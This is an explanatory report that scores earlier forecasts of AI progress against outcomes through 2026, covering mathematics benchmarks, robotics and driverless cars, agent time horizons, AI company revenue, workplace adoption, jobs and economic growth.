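Measured in years, the largest error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve one of the seven, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

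The previous edition of this long-running survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Respondents to a mid-2022 edition also underestimated the pace of progress. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do so within months, according to Planned Obsolescence.

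The researchers' median date was off by 28 years, but a median does not show how much probability they gave to an early solution. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts directly for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, although the public had been much more cautious than the experts about FrontierMath. Todd, who was on the panel, put the chance by December 2027 at 7%.

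Some of the low probabilities had little to do with what AI could do. The Millennium Prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many panellists with low forecasts thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible dates for an award, however AI progressed. Others relied on the historical rate of only one of the seven problems solved in 25 years. Correcting the panellists' views of AI would not have fixed either source of error.

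Many of the doubts did concern AI itself. One mathematician on the panel contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted pupils spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with the Millennium problems, which can take a career. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing truly new ideas. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. He expected it to take a year or a year and a half. The solution took about 20 months and came from a competitor.

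Mathematicians had adopted AI quickly by then. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. That month OpenAI released ten new results, including a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some researchers were impressed, while others thought AI's results had not opened up significant new areas of theory. Neither the researcher survey's question nor LEAP's covers that kind of work, so the misses on famous problems do not show whether people underestimate AI there too.

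### Why the forecasts were low

The forecasters' written reasons best support the simple explanation that many of them did not extend the trends they could see. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations supplied in the 2025 survey and concluded that the low forecasts for Cybench came partly from neglecting the existing trend and dwelling on how hard the test was. LEAP panellists with low forecasts for FrontierMath commonly thought that the fastest progress was already over. A panellist with a high forecast noted that the record had been rising by about five points every couple of months. Starting from 19% in April 2025, that pace leads to about 40% at the end of the year, which is almost exactly what happened.

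In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat an algorithm that extended current trends. But that result covers all 38 questions, and the algorithm did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

Extending trends would not have been enough to predict the biggest surprises. On FrontierMath, a gain of five points every two months gives only about 61% for September 2026, and continuing the 2025 gain in log-odds gives about 67%, both far below 94%. MATH's creators had looked at the trend and concluded that progress would be slow. A commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at how quickly scores rise after a new benchmark comes out. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

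AI developers also work to raise scores on particular tests, though some forecasters doubted they would. One LEAP panellist with a low forecast for FrontierMath wrote that current companies were not focused on solving maths, while panellists with high forecasts called maths a priority for those companies. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development, and it has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). This shows that the company cared about the subject, though not that it trained its models on those problems. Many people expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because strong hacking ability would bring more scrutiny.

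This explanation can also lead forecasters to expect too much progress. Some who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had correctly pointed out that many companies were trying hard to improve them.

Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can often check the answer. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train the model on those. OpenAI did this on a small scale for the model that set the MATH record in 2023. It meant only to teach the model a format, but *AI forecasting two years in* credits the step with about 8 points of that year's 18-point gain. In LEAP, panellists with high forecasts for FrontierMath mentioned that answers are easy to check. A panellist with a low forecast wrote that there was too little high-quality mathematics written by people to train on. Automatic checking eases that shortage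 because the model can train on its own worked solutions.

But AI does not always progress quickly on tasks that are easy to check. In Steinhardt's contest, AI fell short of the forecast on only one test, naming the objects in altered images, and a computer can check those answers as easily as it can check a sum.

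## The record on robots, driverless cars and AI agents

The claim that some AI forecasts are too optimistic is mostly about machines that act on their own, such as robots, driverless cars and software agents. A good test would be to have one panel forecast dates for both physical tasks and desk work, because any general optimism would affect both. A 2016 survey came close to doing this.

### The 2016 survey

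*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent received a random selection of the 32 milestones, and at least 24 people estimated when AI would reach each one. Partly different groups made the estimates for laundry-folding and essay-writing, but only chance could have made one group more optimistic than the other.

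Levermore (2023) checked which milestones AI had reached by early 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He counted 10, and estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. He then used the Brier score to test how their forecasts would have done if they had predicted a longer or shorter wait for every milestone. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

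| Change to the panel's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Every wait multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Every wait divided or multiplied by 1.5 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

This was a small trial of the uniform shift, and shifting the forecasts in either direction made them worse. The scores are rough, though, because Levermore usually rounded the panel's probabilities down and had to judge some outcomes himself. He thought the true number of milestones reached could be anywhere from seven to 15.

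Despite the good overall score, Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the panel expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. He did not test the effect of moving the dates for text earlier and the dates for robots later.

The games are weaker evidence than they look. Asterisk counted six milestones that came before their median date and six that came after it or were overdue. Three of the overdue ones were computer games: StarCraft, Angry Birds and a group of Atari games that AI had to learn in 20 minutes. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then. But they were forecasting what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, and a grader can see only what somebody has done. If the big laboratories lost interest in Angry Birds, the forecast may still have been right about what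 was feasible.

### Robots

Only three of the 32 milestones needed a physical robot. Asterisk's table gives the median dates from the 2016 survey and its 2022 repeat, in which mostly different researchers answered the same questions.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | mid-2021 | 2027 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2026 | 2027 |
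| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 |

When Levermore did his scoring, only the laundry date had passed, so the finding that robotics was behind rested mainly on one overdue milestone. If a panel gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by a certain date, it should be missed half the time.

The exact dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues combined answers to two versions of each question, one asking for a year and the other for a probability. Their method gives a median of late 2024 for LEGO and 2028 for the race, so the forecast date for the race is only now approaching.

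By 2026 there was somewhat better evidence that robotics milestones were late. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, wrote that the humanoid companies had not yet demonstrated any practical work (Brooks, 2026). He said that their robots mostly pinched objects between two fingers, far too slowly to be useful, and that no company had shown a robot hand handling several small objects at once. His account is indirect evidence, because a pair of fixed arms could also meet the laundry and LEGO milestones. If it fairly describes robot hands in general, laundry-folding was more than four years late.

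The panel's forecast for mathematics was about three decades too late, a much larger error than its forecast for laundry, which was too early. Its median for AI that routinely proves theorems fit for a top journal was 43 years away, in about 2059. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026. General optimism cannot explain why the same pool of researchers made errors in opposite directions.

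Even Brooks, a well-known sceptic, now thinks he was too hopeful about robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, most of them that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He expected no robot before 2028 that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, or help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, declared both predictions correct 18 months early, because nobody had convincingly demonstrated either kind of robot. He expects the real dates to be much later. Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his current company makes a different kind of robot for warehouses and factories, but he also founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

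Some company leaders have been far more optimistic. Brooks cites one who said humanoid robots would be in 10% of American households by 2030, a pace of adoption that no earlier technology came close to matching. That forecast isn't due yet. Other industry leaders told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that humanoids were overhyped, so not every company forecast needs the same discount.

This record supports moving robot dates later, but only modestly, because it consists of a few milestones. Such a correction could also stop working suddenly. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the laundry date moved five and a half years later, as though the researchers gave about the same wait each time. Asterisk suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of a task. Forecasts made that way are too early until the task is nearly solved, and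 then they are too late.

In 2022, the researchers again predicted that several writing and question-answering tasks were years away, shortly before ChatGPT could do them. If robots improved as abruptly, a correction based on the years when robotics progressed slowly would make robotics forecasts worse.

### Company promises about driverless cars

Brooks has kept a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them had target years up to 2025, and none of those 18 had come true by January 2026.

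That is a very bad record, but it doesn't support a precise correction. The promises came without probabilities, and the size of the error is still unknown because the promised events have not happened. Brooks also chose the promises himself, so the chart may leave out more modest ones.

The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. In the 2010s, people expected to buy one and send it anywhere, but Brooks points out that the term now mostly refers to taxi services. An executive who promised to sell self-driving cars and a forecaster who predicted driverless taxis were therefore predicting different things.

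Tesla's more recent promises were too early by a smaller margin. In October 2025 its chief executive said the company would have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double the fleet, to about 60. He also wanted to launch in six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found that the company had launched in none of them.

Much of this came about a year later. Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in November 2026, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, though registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Dallas, one of the six cities, had a service by then. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that Tesla's purpose-built taxi would start in Miami, another of the six, on 10 December.

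Tesla had promised too much for 2025, but Brooks then underestimated its progress in 2026. He judged in January that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By October, its cars had driven 558,000 miles with no safety monitor aboard in their best week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has a better record of keeping its promises. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. For 2026 it promised five more cities, for a total of ten. By November it had 13 operating areas in the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). An area may not correspond exactly to a city, but discounting Waymo's plan as heavily as the older promises would have produced a forecast that was far too low.

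Waymo was announcing where it would send a working service within about a year, while many of the executives on Brooks's chart were predicting a product that nobody had yet built. The evidence supports a large discount for predictions about unbuilt products, but not the same discount for the near-term plans of a company that usually carries them out.

### Independent forecasts of driverless cars

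Forecasts from people with nothing to sell have been different. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. It is too early to score that forecast, but the date is too close to dismiss.

Brooks's list from 2018 has more dates that can be checked. He predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

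Brooks doesn't accept that the prediction failed, because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do, and Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that Waymo chooses his pick-up point and rarely drops him at his own door.

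These are reasonable objections to calling the service fully driverless. But Brooks relaxed that standard himself in mid-2026 when he reviewed another prediction, that 50 of the 100 largest American cities would not have such taxis before 2028. He counted services like Waymo's, which use remote helpers, and still expected to be right. Under the same rule, the 2032 prediction would have been wrong by about eight years, unless the restrictions on pick-up points still disqualified the service.

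The wording of Brooks's predictions also limits what his scorecards can show. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is wrong only if it happens before then, so it is correct even if the event comes in 2060 or never. His many successes therefore show that he rarely underestimated progress, but not whether his dates were close. Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

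Waymo's position in late 2026 shows how much a forecast's result depends on the question. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter. By those measures, driverless taxis are well established in several cities.

Waymo's driverless cars are not on freeways, however. On 5 November three of them entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year. Before the pause, Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas.

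Driverless cars as a whole provide no good estimate of bias, because two forecasters could have been equally optimistic, one predicting half a million weekly rides and the other routine freeway travel, and only one would look right today. Long-range company promises were much too early, while the most prominent independent forecast of a city taxi service was probably too late.

### Software agents on tests

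Forecasts of AI agents are about either how well agents do on tests or how much work people can hand over to them. The forecasts of test performance have been too low.

The best documented forecast is Cotra's, published on Planned Obsolescence in January. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, and 24 hours was about 2.3 doublings above the record at the time. If METR's February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is right, 1.3 of those doublings had already happened with ten months left.

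However, that estimate was very uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would mean almost no progress since January, to 66 hours, which would be far above her 80th percentile. The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that only 19 software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and that for many long tasks METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four reliably.

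Cotra relied on more than that estimate when she decided she had been too cautious. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, although these came with unusually precise specifications.

The panel's forecasts at the stricter 80% success rate were also too low, and the measurements there are less uncertain because the tasks are shorter. Most forecasters expected a horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that AI reached it in April, about eight months early. Doubling the panel's figure would have given his own forecast of six hours (with a range of about five to nine), which looked on track in October.

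Forecasts of time horizons therefore seem to need an upward correction, as many benchmark forecasts do. This doesn't apply to every forecast, since the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster overall progress than occurred. It may also become impossible to check later forecasts in this way. In METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

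### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra also forecast AI's performance on tasks outside METR's set. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten in mid-August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
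|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
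| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

She concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

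By a simple count of successes, her forecasts were about right as a group. Five tasks at 80% and five at 20% give an expected five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady rate. AI had clearly managed two by then, or four if the story game and the mathematics paper count. The best evidence that her forecasts were too low comes from mathematics.

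Scoring the doubtful cases required a lot of judgement. The mathematics paper counts only in spirit, because several people told Cotra that agents could find a proof but could not explain it well enough to write the paper. On the birthday party, one of the two AI models answered that an agent had probably organised one somewhere without anyone reporting it, and the other disagreed. Cotra leaned towards the second view, but suspected that an agent might manage it if someone spent more effort and money than a child's party would normally justify.

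She was much surer about the wedding, because people would pay for an agent that could do the whole job and she thought she would have heard of the first one. She expected agents' lapses in reliability and judgement to matter most on a project of that size.

Her choice of tasks may also have favoured AI. She picked them partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes makes them easier for AI systems than most work. But several people whose views she respects had told her in January that the forecasts were probably a little too bullish.

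### Work handed over to agents

AI agents with high test scores are not yet dependable replacements for staff. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that led its combined index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

Research is a harder test of independence because the agent has to decide what to try. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which the model had never seen. The human method trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that a leading model's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth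 of computing time on experiments.

The test used a single human method, which Epoch AI already knew worked. Many human researchers trying to invent a new training method would also fail to match it. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably do such research alone, but it does not measure how far they fell short of a typical researcher.

People who work with the models do get more done as the models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. This was one task with a clear measure of success, and people were still directing the work.

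Such gains do not show up everywhere. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the public records of seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish and a contest to compress text. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities did.

These results do not prove that forecasts of delegated work were too high, because a disappointing result is a forecasting error only if somebody predicted a better one. Cotra's forecasts are among the few with a probability and a date, and they have held up reasonably well. She gave the wedding only a 20% chance and the birthday party 80%. If no agent can organise the party by the end of December, that one miss will be far too little evidence to justify lowering other forecasts.

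In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Epoch AI's test makes that look unlikely, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. In August she concluded that her ten milestones were arriving early, but decided that this did not necessarily justify mechanically raising her probabilities for extreme outcomes like this one.

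## The record on revenue, adoption, jobs and economic growth

Forecasts of sales, jobs and output are easier to score than forecasts of delegated work, because companies and statistical agencies publish the figures. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much too low, and forecasts of AI use at work were somewhat too low. Panels that expected little effect on jobs or growth by now were roughly right. People who want to lower forecasts about AI in the real world often treat its economic impact as one kind of question, which overlooks these differences.

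### Revenue and investment

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. On this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' end-of-2026 forecast of $90 billion months early, and Todd puts them at $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, gives a figure of $105 billion for August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

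The two companies would have reached a total of $90 billion by tripling in 2026, as they did in 2024. They grew more than fourfold in 2025, and their growth then sped up, although a forecaster had good reason to expect a slowdown because companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger.

Forecasters with bolder views, and the companies themselves, also guessed too low.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast figure | Outcome so far |
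|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion in August |
| Cotra, January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, December 2026 | $110 billion | $105 billion in August, without xAI |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| OpenAI's budget | Its own growth in 2026 | 2.2 times | About 2.4 times by September |
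| Anthropic's projection | Its own growth in 2026 | 4 times or less | About 7 times by July |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, yet its revenue figure for the largest company was less than 60% of what Anthropic was earning. The companies' own revenue plans come from press reports that Epoch AI summarised. A company has reason to give investors a target it can beat, so these plans may have been lower than its real expectations. Even so, they are a reason not to discount everything AI companies predict, because the plans were too low even though the companies' leaders expected AI capabilities to arrive sooner than they did.

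Reported outcomes also need checking. In September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but the press later corrected the figure to about $50 billion (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The $70 billion was an estimate of OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's accounting method, made for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this.

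The superforecasters' forecast is still wrong after the correction, because You and Bye had counted OpenAI at only a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's method raises the combined total, but its $65 billion would have to be nearly a quarter lower to bring the August figure down to $90 billion. The accounting matters more for questions about OpenAI alone. A question about its revenue in September 2026 could have resolved at $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the wording.

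Todd's $225 billion could still prove too high. If it mostly covers these two companies, they would have to more than double their August revenue by the end of December to reach it. You and Bye roughly estimated that the companies' previous doubling took about four months, and thought growth within 2026 might already be slowing.

Experts also seem to have underestimated investment. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel how much private money would go into AI companies worldwide, and the median expert expected $260 billion in 2030, twice the 2024 figure. Private investment had already reached $344.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Investment could fall before 2030, so the forecast may still prove correct. Much of the 2025 total came from a few very large deals, including $40 billion for OpenAI, which make yearly totals hard to predict.

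### Use at work

The same panel forecast how much of Americans' working time would involve help from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. On its face, this is another underestimate.

The panellists had started from a figure that was too low. Murphy and colleagues, using an early version of an academic paper, told them that the share was 2% in November 2024. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel therefore expected the share to double in about a year, but on the revised figures it rose by about two-fifths. If the panellists had known the revised starting point and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, which would have been too high. A correction based only on the gap between the 4% forecast and the 5.7% outcome would raise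 the next forecast, even though the panel had overestimated the growth rate.

The figures come from a quarterly survey in which American workers aged 18 to 64 report their own use of AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives a share of 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. The LEAP panel's median expert expected 18% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. The share will be roughly 12% at the end of 2030 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, and roughly 20% if it keeps growing by the same proportion. With less than two years of data, nobody can yet tell which is more likely, or whether the experts' forecast needs raising or lowering. Both calculations give less than 10% for the end of 2027. Todd expected 12% by then, and he thinks his forecast could still be on track.

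How far AI has spread also depends on what the survey counts:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Organisations that use AI, worldwide survey | 88% |
| Employed Americans who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| American work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% |
| American work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% |

Stanford HAI, the source of the first figure, also found that in almost every business function, fewer than a tenth of organisations had deployed AI agents. The predictions that nearly every organisation would use AI by now and that AI would save workers little time could both have been right.

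Even a survey of workers can measure AI adoption in more than one way. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a survey in which nearly 14,000 workers reported which of their occupation's main tasks they perform and which of those AI regularly helps them complete. The researchers calculated both the share of workers in an occupation who use AI and the share of people doing a particular task who use AI for it. Forecasters of adoption need to specify which share they are predicting.

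### Jobs

The boldest predictions about jobs are not due yet. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also suggested overall unemployment could reach 10% to 20% in that time. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he gave no date or number, so his prediction can't be scored.

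Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried in 2026 that the year's college graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked American household survey data for June, July and August and found no jump in graduate unemployment compared with earlier summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase. Because Fink gave no probability, this is weak evidence of a habit of exaggeration.

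Panels of forecasters predicted less dramatic changes. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment by now, and that there has been none.

There are signs of weaker employment among some young workers, though. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had seen no such fall. The declines were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather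 than helping a person do it.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* estimates that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with the other occupations. The gap was about 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Most of it came from firms hiring fewer young people, with layoffs playing a smaller part.

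It is unclear how much AI contributed to the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of it began to open before generative AI was in wide use. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found similar declines among young workers, but no strong link between those declines and employers' adoption of generative AI.

These results are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take a job in an occupation less exposed to AI, which widens the gap between occupations without raising unemployment. Forecasts of which occupations young people enter and of their unemployment rate could therefore err in opposite directions.

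If the gap kept widening by about four points a year, it would be around 36% in May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. That is not directly comparable with losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but it suggests that the effect on young workers would have to speed up for his prediction to come true. Employers expect some acceleration. About a third of the organisations in Stanford HAI's report expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and in nearly every business function they expected larger cuts than they had already seen.

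The LEAP panel also forecast the share of beginners among new hires at 15 leading technology companies. In late 2025, people with no more than a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% through 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some panellists blamed AI and others blamed the wider economy, so even a correct forecast would not show whether AI was responsible.

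### Productivity and growth

In March 2026 Karger and colleagues published forecasts of the American economy from five groups: economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The five groups therefore expected somewhat faster growth than those forecasters did, but not an economic upheaval.

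The economists expected growth to stay close to past rates even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. The economists expected little change in growth because new technologies spread slowly, the population is ageing, and infrastructure could become a bottleneck.

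The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming rapid AI progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists then expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% today to 55% by 2050. If these economists underestimate AI's abilities, that alone justifies only a small increase in their growth forecast. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it by only about a percentage point, unless the economists are also wrong about how such AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was about those economic effects rather than how fast AI would improve.

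Published estimates of AI's economic contribution vary widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it.

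None of these estimates has reached its target date, and neither have the most dramatic ones. Two researchers gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can broadly replace human labour. Amodei described growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a dream scenario and perhaps a goal, so it should not count as a failed forecast if it does not happen.

In the survey of American workers, the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If workers had used all the extra saved time to produce more, AI would have raised productivity growth by about a third of a percentage point a year. That is more than Acemoglu's or Arnon's estimate and slightly less than the bottom of the OECD's range. The figure is rough because workers estimated their own time savings, and some may have used the time for longer breaks.

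A gain of that size is hard to see in national figures. American output per hour rose 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, described that growth as steady but unspectacular.

Panels that expected no dramatic change by now have been right, but this is a weak test of their judgement, since any forecaster who ignored AI and extended past growth would also have been right. The 2.5% growth forecast will also be hard to learn from, because if growth turns out to be 2.0%, the half-point error could come from interest rates, immigration or a recession.

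AI can also raise GDP before anyone finds it useful, because building data centres counts as output. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025. A growth forecast could therefore be right because of construction, even if the forecaster was wrong about what AI would do for other businesses.

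### Why sales can outrun the output statistics

Much of the explanation is that the AI market is still small relative to the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. A forecast of half that amount would be a huge error for revenue, but the missing $100 billion would be less than 0.1% of world output, too small to stand out in growth statistics.

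The new spending is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents, which became good enough late in 2025 for many more people to pay for them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose more than eightfold from the start of 2025 to the end of March 2026, from about $6.5 billion to about $55 billion. The share of American work hours assisted by AI grew by only about half between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The revenue is worldwide and the survey of work hours is American, but much of the increase in revenue probably came from heavier use by people who already used AI. A software company can spend many times more on coding agents without changing how a hospital or a building firm works.

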